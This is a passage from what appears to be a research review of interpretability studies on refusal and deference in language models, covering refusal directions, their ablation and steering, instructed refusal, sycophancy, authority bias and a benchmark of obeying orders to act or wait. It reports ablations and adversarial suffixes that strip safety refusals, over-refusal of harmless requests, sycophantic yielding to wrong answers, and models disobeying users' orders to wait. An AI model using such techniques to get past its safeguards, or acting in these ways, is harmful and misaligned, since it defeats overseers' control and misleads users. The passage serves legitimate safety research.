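In both models, the information that Reblitz-Richardson identified concerns the content of the request. If refusal uses only that information, a model that declines to write a phishing email is responding to the email's harmfulness, without using any representation of what its developer wants. But the experiment didn't test for such a representation, and it could be among the inputs to refusal that lay outside the moral directions, which made up about three-quarters of the total in OLMo-3.

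### Traces of harm in the refusal direction

If Arditi's direction encoded only the decision to decline, adding it to a request that the model already refuses should change little. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested this in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* with questions about Gemma-2-9B itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The model normally declines these with remarks about being a language model. They then added a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts.

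The model still refused, but the reasons it gave changed. Safety vocabulary such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, while steering with random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16. When Khindkar and Povarova asked for the text of its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it could not share information "that could be used to harm others". The experiment used only ten such prompts, but the responses to all ten shifted in the same way.

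So the direction affects both the refusal and the stated reason for it. This needn't contradict the reply inversion results, because a model could mention harm in a refusal without classifying the request as harmful. That would also explain why steered models gave odd reasons for not discussing yoga.

The direction's origin also suggests a mixture. Arditi's group found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the directions they took from chat models. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same contrast in the base and chat versions of OLMo-3 and found a cosine of 0.155 between the two resulting directions. That is far above the chance level of 0.012, but only 2.4% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. Harmful prompts in the base model could still be distinguishable from harmless ones along the chat model's direction, since even a small part of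 a large difference is measurable. But in OLMo-3, post-training seems to have created most of the direction instead of attaching refusal to an existing harm concept.

### Many directions that control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. They started with a random vector and adjusted it automatically in small steps to improve a score. A vector scored higher if ablating it reduced refusal, steering with it increased refusal, and answers to harmless requests changed little. Arditi's group had used much the same criteria to choose among its candidates.

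Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. The new directions removed refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. In Qwen2.5 14B, jailbreaks succeeded about 76% of the time after ablating either kind of direction, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the difference in means and only to 67.9 with the new direction. Much of the larger drop therefore came from something other than the loss of refusal. This weakens the suggestion that a model becomes more willing to accept its user's false beliefs just because it can no longer refuse.

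Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They began with N vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another and considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

These combinations form a cone. A three-dimensional example is the space between three edges that meet at the corner of a room. If the search succeeds, every direction inside the cone controls refusal, so the researchers call it a concept cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

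The directions in a cone also aren't interchangeable, and different ones seem to work best on different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, the group tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on each request and kept the most successful. With few attempts, this worked better than randomly sampling the same number of answers using a single direction.

These results undermine the inference that a model has a single refusal variable because one direction is enough to control refusal. A cone contains infinitely many directions that would pass tests like Arditi's, so finding one that passes doesn't show that the model stores refusal as a single number along that direction. A cone also doesn't show that the model has infinitely many refusal variables, since most of the directions in it overlap heavily.

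### Why independence requires more than a right angle

One might count refusal variables by counting directions at right angles. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves the projection on r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

But this equation describes only one point in the computation, and ablating r there can change the projection on v in later layers. Suppose an activation has a projection of 3 on r and 1 on v, and the next layer adds the first number to the second, so the projection on v becomes 4. If a researcher ablates r before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the projection on v stays at 1. Ablating r therefore removes three-quarters of the later projection on v, even though the two directions are at right angles.

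Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer under consideration,

cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating v, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating r, v)

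Here, "after ablating" means after removing the direction at all earlier layers too. Overlapping directions will generally violate the equations immediately, and orthogonal directions will violate them if any later layer transmits the effect. In practice, the search penalised departures from the equations over the first 90% of layers, so the independence is approximate.

They still found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any one of them produced harmful answers far more often than ablating a random vector, although the directions found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the success rate, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not raise the success rate in this way.

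Text in a prompt can also suppress at least one of these directions. The group searched for suffixes that would suppress the first independent direction, and the resulting prompts got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. This makes it less likely that the direction is an artificial control that no text could affect.

### Many handles and one decision

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But the directions they found could also be different ways of influencing a single decision to refuse. Representational independence requires only that changing one direction doesn't affect the other, so both could still influence the same decision later in the network.

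Suppose that a model adds two independent signals, a and b, and refuses according to their sum:

log-odds of refusing = 2(a + b) − 5

The model makes a single decision based on the sum of two signals, neither of which affects the other. If a harmful request sets both signals to 2, the model refuses 95% of the time. Ablating either signal lowers this to 27%, and ablating both lowers it to less than 1%. As in the experiments, removing both signals reduces refusal more than removing one, even though the model makes only one decision.

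Alternatively, refusal may consist of separate mechanisms, each able to produce a refusal alone. Ablating one should then have little effect on requests that trigger several. Since single ablations did defeat many refusals, either their signals combine somewhere or each mechanism handles different requests. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether ablating different directions unlocks the same requests. The advantage of trying several directions from the cone suggests that the mechanisms handle at least some different requests.

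The search method may also have favoured directions that influence the same decision. Wollschläger and colleagues generated their target answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction and their target refusals by adding it, so they trained all their directions to reproduce the effects of that one. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

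To show that there is one decision, researchers would need to find a variable z that comes after the signals but before the model selects its words. A shared effect on the output isn't enough, because everything in a language model ends in next-token probabilities. Ablating any of the signals should lower z. Restoring z to its normal value while the signal remains ablated should bring refusal back, and lowering z alone should stop refusal. If refusal stays low after they restore z, the signal must also affect refusal by another route. The same test could apply to deference, using signals about the user's wishes and the developer's policy.

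Khindkar and Povarova took a step towards such a test by asking whether Gemma-2-9B has separate refusal circuits for harmful requests and for questions about itself, or two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. At layers 9, 20 and 31, they removed the 250 sparse autoencoder latents most closely associated with each kind of request. At layer 20, the effects were largely separate. Removing the latents for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the latents for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

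Removing the latents for harm at layer 31 raised compliance on a five-point scale by 0.75 points for harmful requests and 0.65 for questions about the model itself. Khindkar and Povarova still favour separate circuits because the two sets of latents begin to matter at different depths. They attribute the late overlap to the production of refusal language.

But two detectors that start working at different depths and feed a shared refusal mechanism would also produce roughly this overlap in the late layers. The uncertainty is large, since each test used only 10 to 20 prompts and the effect on questions about the model could be as small as 0.05 points. The comparison also covers only two kinds of refusal, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven. Restoring the late signal after an earlier ablation would better distinguish the two explanations, but Khindkar and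 Povarova did not try it.

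## Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A text-only model may explain that it can't transcribe a recording, or ask what the user means by "this". It may also decline an ordinary question because the prompt told it to decline everything. If the refusal direction is a precedent for a single deference variable, it should control these refusals too. The instructed refusals matter most because the model is obeying someone when it makes them.

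### Eleven categories of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al., February 2026, since revised) compares eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that a model can't properly fulfil: incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks it doesn't support, and questions that treat it as a person. For each category, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones.

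In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles (−0.06) to one from XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Many of the 55 pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and the median was 0.57. The average was 0.71 between two safety categories, 0.64 between two of the other four categories, and 0.42 between a safety category and one of the others. These differences aren't sampling noise, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 or more.

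The choice of harmless prompts probably affects these numbers. Ten of the eleven directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, and subtracting a shared average makes those ten directions more alike. The XSTest direction uses its own harmless prompts, which may partly explain why it looks so unlike the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests.

### What steering merges

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts, but also at least 88% of the harmless ones. They describe this as a shared "one-dimensional control knob" that trades refusal against over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

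The directions are easier to tell apart at lower strengths. The table shows how many harmless prompts Gemma refused for a selection of them.

| Direction taken from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Unsupported requests | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Indeterminate requests | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Help with crimes | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 82% | 100% | 100% |

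When a model refuses nearly everything, steering it along different directions can't produce very different behaviour. The revised paper acknowledges this and says the near-identical behaviour appears as steering strength becomes high, while the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength. The directions also fail to act as a shared control for refusal in at least one case. When the researchers steered Qwen-7B along the direction for incomplete requests, it stopped refusing 60% of the harmful prompts it normally refuses.

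The directions differ more in how they make the model refuse. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it couldn't understand the question. The direction for questions that treat it as a person made it say that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing, and the crime direction made it say that stealing is wrong. In a larger test of 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of Gemma's refusals under the direction for unsupported requests cited its own limitations, and 88% of those under the crime direction cited safety or ethics. Llama-3 8B was less consistent, and often cited safety even under directions from categories unrelated to safety.

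These styles could reflect the topics of the prompts more than the type of refusal. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's capabilities raised the number of refusals that cited capability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings had little or no effect, so the style of refusal can be only partly separated from the topic.

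### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues explain the common effect using sparse autoencoder latents. At three layers of Gemma, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They kept the top 1,000 for each category, and many latents appeared on all eleven lists. Others appeared on only one or a few lists and seemed to track narrower topics, such as requests for drawings or exact predictions of the future.

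On this account, each direction is a different mixture of the same core latents, plus some specialised ones. Steering along any of these directions activates enough of the core latents to make the model refuse, while the specialised latents influence the reason it gives. Steering with a small set of the top latents also produced refusals, whereas random latents had a much weaker effect.

The size of the core, meaning the latents common to all eleven lists, is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper counts 591, 517 and 421 of them at layers 9, 20 and 31, while the revised version counts 878, 893 and 882. The revised figures can't be right as they stand, because the same appendix lists pairs of categories that share only 787, 767 and 731 latents at those layers, and a set common to all eleven lists can't be larger than the set common to two of them. The earlier figures are consistent with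 the counts for these pairs.

Even 421 shared latents out of 1,000 is far more than chance would produce. But the shared harmless prompts contribute to this overlap too, because a latent that is rarely active on them tends to rank higher on most of the lists. A shared latent also may not represent the same thing in each category. When Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the latents based on the prompts that activated them most, it labelled latent 550 as a request for harmful public communications in one dataset and as a request for an unsupported medium in another.

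### What ablation separates

People on both sides of the argument about deference can cite this paper. The common core and the fact that many directions produce the same behaviour support treating refusal as a good precedent, while the low cosines count against it. Steering can't settle the disagreement, because steering along one direction affects overlapping directions much more than ablating it does. At the median cosine of 0.57, steering one unit along the first direction pushes activations 0.57 units along the second, but ablating the first leaves about two-thirds of the second's squared length.

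Two directions at right angles can also produce the same behaviour if both overlap with a third. In Gemma, the directions for XSTest and incomplete requests barely overlap, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with a direction from a separate set of safety-related requests. Steering along either one therefore pushes the activations towards this safety direction.

Ablation results are more mixed and depend heavily on how researchers choose their prompts. In Gemma, ablating directions from single categories removed 0% to 14% of refusals, and the hate-speech direction removed less than 1% even of safety refusals. Joad and colleagues see this as strong evidence for multiple directions, but a direction's failure to remove refusals of its own kind is little evidence that other kinds are separate. Two directions built from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts each, all from the same dataset, removed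 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. The more successful one used prompts labeled in the dataset as refused or answered.

It makes more sense to take a direction that clearly works on safety refusals and test its effect on other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues ablated the more successful direction in three models, and the table shows the share of refusals that disappeared.

| Model | Safety and content-policy refusals removed | Other refusals removed |
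|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 97% | 60% |
| Qwen-7B | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 25% |

The results differ between the two groups in Gemma but are mostly similar in Qwen-7B. For Llama-3 8B the figures were 65% and 53%, but these are harder to interpret because the test used prompts that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may not have refused all of them before the intervention. The direction came only from safety-related prompts, which could explain some of the gap. But directions built from a mixture of all eleven categories removed an average of only 35% of the other refusals in Gemma.

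Some of the surviving refusals may also be sensible responses with no refusal mechanism behind them. A text-only model still can't transcribe a recording after ablation, so stating this is accurate and isn't deference. The automatic classifier counts some clarifying questions as refusals, including one that asks for more information before suggesting where to take a friend for dinner.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

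Differences in topic and phrasing may also make the categories look further apart than they are. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and one for a real private individual's number, which it shouldn't reveal. Each request has a similarly worded counterpart that the model can answer.

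The group computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting activations on the answerable versions. They used three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. The highest cosine between the two directions at any layer was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, well above the 0.42 average between the two groups in Joad and colleagues' study.

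Linear probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. Probes trained to distinguish safety refusals from answerable requests were 80–86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, while probes trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, not far above guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probes partly learned to recognise unfamiliar names, which would not help them identify private or illegal requests.

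They propose that refusal works by "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and then determines the grounds. In the final layers, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. This explains how one mechanism could produce both the common effect of steering and the different reasons given for refusing. But the order is doubtful, because a model has to detect that a person is fictional or a number is private before it has a reason to refuse. The unequal transfer also appears from the early layers onwards, so some information about the type of refusal seems to be present before the supposed commitment.

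The group used only steering to test how the directions affect behaviour. Steering generally raised refusal, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. They didn't ablate the shared direction, so they can't show that both kinds of refusal depend on it.

### How many dimensions control refusal

None of the prompts in these two studies includes an instruction to refuse. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They compared safety refusal with what they call refusal in general contexts, which includes refusing because of an instruction.

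They generalised from one direction to a subspace, the set of all combinations of k directions. Steering adds some combination of them to the activations, and ablation removes everything that lies in the subspace. They defined a steerability score S(k) as the share of answers that both show the intended change and remain coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if t directions control it reliably and, for both steering and ablation,

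S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t

The score should improve, or at least not fall, as dimensions are added up to t, and then level off. If refusal is one-dimensional in this sense, a single direction reliably induces and suppresses it, and adding a second direction helps very little. Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, using three methods to find them.

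Safety refusal passed this test with one dimension in both models, but more than one direction worked. The different methods found distinct directions with similar effects, much as Wollschläger and colleagues had. The exception in Llama was principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before it looks for directions, and so discards the vector that Arditi and colleagues used.

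Even a five-dimensional subspace did not reliably control refusal in general contexts. In Llama, ablation was ineffective at every subspace size. In Qwen, it could change whether the model refused, but it also made many answers incoherent, perhaps because the model also uses parts of the subspace for other abilities.

This contrast is limited evidence because the two subspaces came from different kinds of text. For safety refusal, the group compared harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. For general refusal, they paired the same harmless question with a prewritten refusal and a prewritten helpful answer, and compared activations at the end of the answer. The resulting subspace may therefore represent what a refusal looks like instead of what leads a model to refuse. If so, ablating it probably wouldn't stop the model from refusing. So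 the failure with five dimensions doesn't show that general refusal needs more than five.

Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other also couldn't have isolated a deference direction, because both texts contained the same question and neither contained an order to refuse.

### Refusing because the prompt says so

A more important experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using only the subspace from safety refusal, which clearly works on ordinary harmful requests. Wang and colleagues ablated this subspace and tested the models on four kinds of prompt.

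| Prompt | Source of the refusal | After ablating the safety subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Safety training | Refusal largely disappears |
| Harmful request, with an order to refuse harmful ones | Safety training and the order | Refusal largely disappears |
| Harmful request, with an order to refuse everything | Safety training and the order | Refusal mostly remains |
| Harmless request, with an order to refuse everything | The order alone | Refusal mostly remains |

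The last row is the purest case of instructed refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the differences between nuclear fission and fusion, and the prompt also tells the model to refuse all requests. The unedited Qwen model says it can't help. It has no safety reason to decline and could easily answer, so this is a cleaner test than a request to transcribe a missing recording.

A model that refuses because it was instructed to, for example when told not to explain nuclear fission, is obeying. Ablating the best-known single direction for refusal leaves this form of deference largely intact, but it makes models answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. If the direction were a general deference variable, ablating it should also have made the models more likely to ignore the instruction and explain nuclear fission. Ablation seems to remove one particular objection,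 after which the model still follows other instructions.

A separate route for instructed refusal would also explain why safety guidelines in the system prompt still worked on Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-2 models.

The second row is harder to explain, because the ablated models follow an order to refuse all requests but not an order to refuse harmful ones. Perhaps the direction carries information about harm, so ablating it stops the models from recognising that the narrower order applies. That would favour the view that the direction represents harm rather than a decision to decline. But the two orders also differ in emphasis. The narrower one is a single sentence about harmful queries, while the broader one tells the model that it is an assistant that must refuse all requests, then repeats this in different words.

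An order with a harmless condition would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could tell an ablated model to refuse only questions about cooking, then ask it one question about soup and one about astronomy. If it refused only the soup question, it could still follow a conditional order, and its failure with harmful requests would more likely be a failure to recognise harm. If it answered both, it may have followed the broad order only because that order was simple and forceful.

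Instructed refusal might still use the safety direction. By default, Wang and colleagues ablated only between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer. An explicit order stays in the prompt, so attention heads in later layers can read it again and might write the same refusal signal back into the residual stream. Ablating at every layer would test this. It would also help to measure how far the activations extend along the safety direction when the unedited model refuses on instruction. A large projection would suggest that the model uses the direction for instructed refusals even though it doesn't need it.

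The experiment is small, with two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and 50 test prompts in each setting. If a behaviour occurs 90% of the time, samples of 50 will typically vary by about eight percentage points up or down. That is precise enough to tell whether refusals mostly disappear or mostly remain, but not to rule out a second safety dimension that adds a few points. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was coherent. The orders produce unusually explicit refusals, so misjudged answers probably can't explain the main difference.

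The group also did not vary who gave the order. In the paper's example, the user's message contains both the question and the order to refuse it, so the model does not have to choose between two parties. The result shows that a model can lose most of its safety refusals and still follow an instruction to refuse, but it does not show whose instruction the model would follow if a user and a developer disagreed.

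## Whether deference to users, authorities and correction shares a direction

If deference is a single variable, the same direction should control whether a model defers to a user, a cited authority, a group of other agents, or the engineers who want to change it. Researchers have compared deference to some of these parties, mostly by asking factual questions that the model can answer correctly on its own and having someone endorse a wrong answer.

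### Pressure from one user and from a group

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) makes the most direct case for unity. It compares sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer to agree with a user, with conformity, in which it goes along with three other agents that agree on a wrong answer. Across 15 models, those that gave in more to a user also tended to give in more to a group (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03). This is some evidence of a common cause, but the cause could be general. A model that changes its answers easily would score high on both, even if it handled users and groups through separate mechanisms.

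Zhang and Chen then recorded activations just before the answer in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B, and used principal component analysis to plot them in two dimensions. Pressure from a user and pressure from a group both moved the activations away from the neutral prompts in similar directions, and aggressive pressure moved them further than mild pressure. They call the region the activations move into a "compliance subspace".

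The paper describes the angles between the sycophancy and conformity shifts as acute but gives no cosines, so the shifts could be anywhere from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular. In InternLM3, sycophancy shifted the activations mainly along the first principal component and conformity mainly along the second, which is at right angles to the first by construction. Both kinds of pressured prompt also contain text in favour of a wrong answer, which the neutral prompts lack. The common shift might represent the presence of that text, whether or not the model goes on to comply.

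Zhang and Chen write about a shared neural mechanism in causal terms, but their design only measures activations and answers. It includes no steering or ablation. Their other main result looks more mechanistic than it is. They define a social signal S and an information signal I from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible answers:

S = L(wrong answer, under pressure) − L(wrong answer, neutral)

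I = L(right answer, neutral) − L(wrong answer, neutral)

A straight line through a plot of S against I separates compliance from resistance with an accuracy of 73% to 90%, depending on the model. But subtracting one definition from the other gives

S − I = L(wrong answer, under pressure) − L(right answer, neutral)

A model choosing between these two answers complies when the wrong one scores higher under pressure. If pressure leaves the right answer's score unchanged, "S is greater than I" is just another way of saying that the model complied. The accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about whether users and groups act through the same mechanism.

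### Removing a source direction and a user direction

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, ran the ablations that Zhang and Chen's argument requires, but they compared a different pair of parties. They kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied who endorsed that answer. In one version, a note attributed the answer to "the verified source", and in the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it.

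The source was usually more persuasive than the user. A verified-source note flipped 45–88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models, while Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly changed. GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers 34.5 percentage points more often when a source endorsed them and 3.1 points less often when a user did. A gap like this doesn't show that the model has separate mechanisms for sources and users, since a source could have a larger effect on the same variable.

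Kumar and Chopra computed a source direction by subtracting mean activations on neutral prompts from those on wrong-source prompts, and computed a user direction in the same way. To check whether models yield to sources merely as part of acting like an assistant, they also computed an assistant direction, the difference between a model's activations in its default persona and its activations when playing other characters. They then removed each direction from the model's activations on both kinds of prompt. The table gives the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

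| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
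| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

The separation is clearest in Qwen3.5. In GPT-OSS, removing the user direction reduced agreement with users by 16 points, roughly half of the original rate of about a third. Removing the source direction made GPT-OSS slightly more likely to agree with users, which would not be expected if a single variable controlled deference.

The split between the two directions is less clear in OLMo-3.1. Removing the source direction lowered agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did, so the source direction seems to matter for both kinds of agreement at this layer. Removing the user direction had no effect on agreement with sources. In a separate run at an earlier layer, the split was closer to the one in Qwen3.5. OLMo-3.1 still gave wrong answers to 55.5% of the user prompts when the source direction was removed, compared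 with 29.0% when the user direction was removed.

The assistant direction made almost no difference in these three models, so the effects probably don't come from the assistant persona. In OLMo-2, however, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with sources more than removing the source direction did, and Kumar and Chopra exclude this model from their causal claim. They did not run the comparison in Gemma-4, because its fitted authority direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement but didn't reliably change the answer.

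For every model in the table, the comparison confounds identity with certainty. A verified source differs from a user who is "pretty sure" in both, and Kumar and Chopra found that hedged source notes persuade less than confident ones. The two directions may therefore partly separate confident claims from tentative ones. Pairing a verified user with an unverified source would help to distinguish the effect of identity from that of certainty.

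They also checked for side effects by removing a closely related authority direction, built from both correct and incorrect endorsements. They detected no loss on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, although the samples were small enough to miss a loss of 6 to 14 points. They didn't test whether the models could still learn from a source that was right, which matters because a model that ignores every source would do very well on a test in which the sources are always wrong.

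### How parallel directions can have different effects

The raw source and user directions had cosines between 0.90 and 0.99. Ablating one should therefore remove at least 81% of the other's squared length, so the separation in the table looks almost impossible.

A small example shows how it can happen. Put the neutral prompt at the origin, and suppose that any endorsement moves the activation one unit along a shared axis. A source also adds 0.2 along another axis, while a user subtracts 0.2:

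source = (1, 0.2), user = (1, −0.2)

The cosine between the user and source directions is 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees. Ablating the user direction from the source activation leaves (0.08, 0.38), so the shared component almost disappears while the component that marks the speaker as a source nearly doubles from 0.2. Ablating the source direction from it leaves nothing. If agreement with the source depends on the source-marking component, only ablating the source direction will stop it, whereas ablating either direction would work if agreement depended only on the shared component.

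The results for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS look like the case where the small difference matters. This would also explain how Zhang and Chen could be right about the geometry while Kumar and Chopra are right about the behaviour. On a plot, the two shifts would be arrows 23 degrees apart, and it would be reasonable to describe them as a shared subspace. The plot would not show that the model's answers depend heavily on the angle between them. But the two studies compare different parties in different models, so we can't say this explanation covers both until someone runs the same ablations on a user and a group.

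Kumar and Chopra suggest that there is a large shared component that tracks whether an endorsement is present and a smaller one specific to the speaker. They call this an interpretation because their experiments never isolate the shared component.

They did isolate something close to the smaller one. They averaged activations over the words of each cue and subtracted the neutral average, which gave a shift s for sources and a shift u for users. They then took the difference between the two and removed whatever lay along their average:

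m = (s + u) / 2

d = (s − u) − the component of (s − u) along m

Pushing source prompts along d towards the user signal lowered agreement with the source, and pushing user prompts the other way raised agreement with the user. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, the first push closed 55–61% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt without changing the text. Pushing random or shuffled sets of tokens did almost nothing. This is good causal evidence that the small difference between the directions affects behaviour, although Kumar and Chopra warn that d may encode more than the speaker's identity. The prompts introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, so expertise still varied with identity.

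Steering results are more consistent with a shared direction. Kumar and Chopra added their authority direction, built from trivia questions with cited sources, during conversations in which a user repeatedly insists on a false premise. Among conversations where the model had at first rejected the premise, this raised the share in which it eventually gave in from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. The increases in the other three models were small enough to be noise, and all these figures come from the most effective setting the researchers tried.

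So a direction built from sources can make a model yield to a user, as we should expect from steering when two directions overlap so much. The result supports a shared component, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that component when it gives in to a user.

### System prompts and social rank

In these experiments, the model and another party disagree about a fact. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) instead gave Llama-3.1-8B two incompatible instructions. For example, the system prompt, where a developer normally sets the rules, asks for at least ten sentences, and the user asks for fewer than five. In other prompts, the user's message contains both instructions and attributes them to a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

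Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction Llama would obey, with AUROCs above 0.89. Zeng found that the probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another, but the direction for conflicts between system and user was nearly orthogonal to all three. Llama also behaved differently in the two cases, usually siding with the majority but often ignoring the system prompt's priority.

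This looks like evidence that deference to a developer's position in the prompt is separate from deference to social rank. The evidence is weaker than the ablation results, partly because the three social conflicts also share a layout, with both demands in the user's message. The probes may also have learned which constraints are easy to satisfy, a problem that affects probes for constraint-following too. Training a probe on conflicts between system and user and testing it on conflicts between a CEO and an intern would be more informative.

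Zeng also tried to make Llama more obedient to the system prompt by adding a steering vector, calculated as the mean activation on majority–minority conflicts minus the mean on system–user conflicts. Zeng tested it on a question about the capital of China with conflicting word limits. When the system prompt required fewer than 5 words and the user asked for more than 30, the vector made the answer shorter. It also made the answer shorter when Zeng swapped the two instructions, which favoured the user's instruction over the system prompt's.

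Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. But a vector that only shortens answers would produce the same results, and a random vector of equal magnitude also shortened answers in the original arrangement. A few case studies are not enough to treat the vector as a general obedience direction.

### Orders to act and orders to wait

Even deference to one user may not be a single quantity. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a game in which a user orders the model to accept a lower payoff. They call a model compliant if it obeys such an order, and aligned if it follows its developer's guidelines as intended. These can conflict because the guidelines may require a model to disregard a user. The benchmark measures compliance but not alignment, and it tests only instructions in the user's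 message.

The game lasts 15 cycles. In one version, the model can take one marshmallow at any time or wait until the end for two, and the user orders it to take one now. Bühler and colleagues count obedience here as exploitability. In the other version, the model gets one marshmallow per cycle, or 15 in total, if it takes them immediately and three if it waits, and the user orders it to wait. They count obedience here as stoppability. Each model played each version 20 times.

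Seven models mostly obeyed both the order to take a marshmallow and the order to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini disobeyed both in nearly every trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always disobeyed the order to take one and always obeyed the order to wait. The remaining model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, often waited until the final cycle and then took a marshmallow, apparently because it treated the session as over.

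Two Claude models obeyed the order to wait, which lost them 12 marshmallows, but disobeyed the order to take, which would have lost them only one. This is a problem for a simple account of deference, in which a model has a fixed amount of deference and weighs it against what it would lose by obeying. On that account, the order to wait should be the first that a model disobeys.

The models chose to wait in all 40 trials. They may treat an order to hold back differently from an order to act, as a developer might want, but a preference for waiting would explain the results equally well. Trials without an instruction would distinguish the two explanations, but the benchmark has none.

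The explanations for disobeying also differ between models. Opus 4.6 disobeyed the order to wait in 19 trials, and in 11 of them its explanation described the order as a test or an attempt at manipulation. GPT-5-mini sometimes followed the order at first and then switched, with the explanation that taking would maximise its marshmallows. A lower score could therefore reflect suspicion of the user, greater weight on the payoff, or less deference. Distinguishing between these would require access to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for most of the models in the benchmark.

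### Vectors for corrigibility, refusal and sycophancy

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) looked for separate directions for corrigibility and six other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

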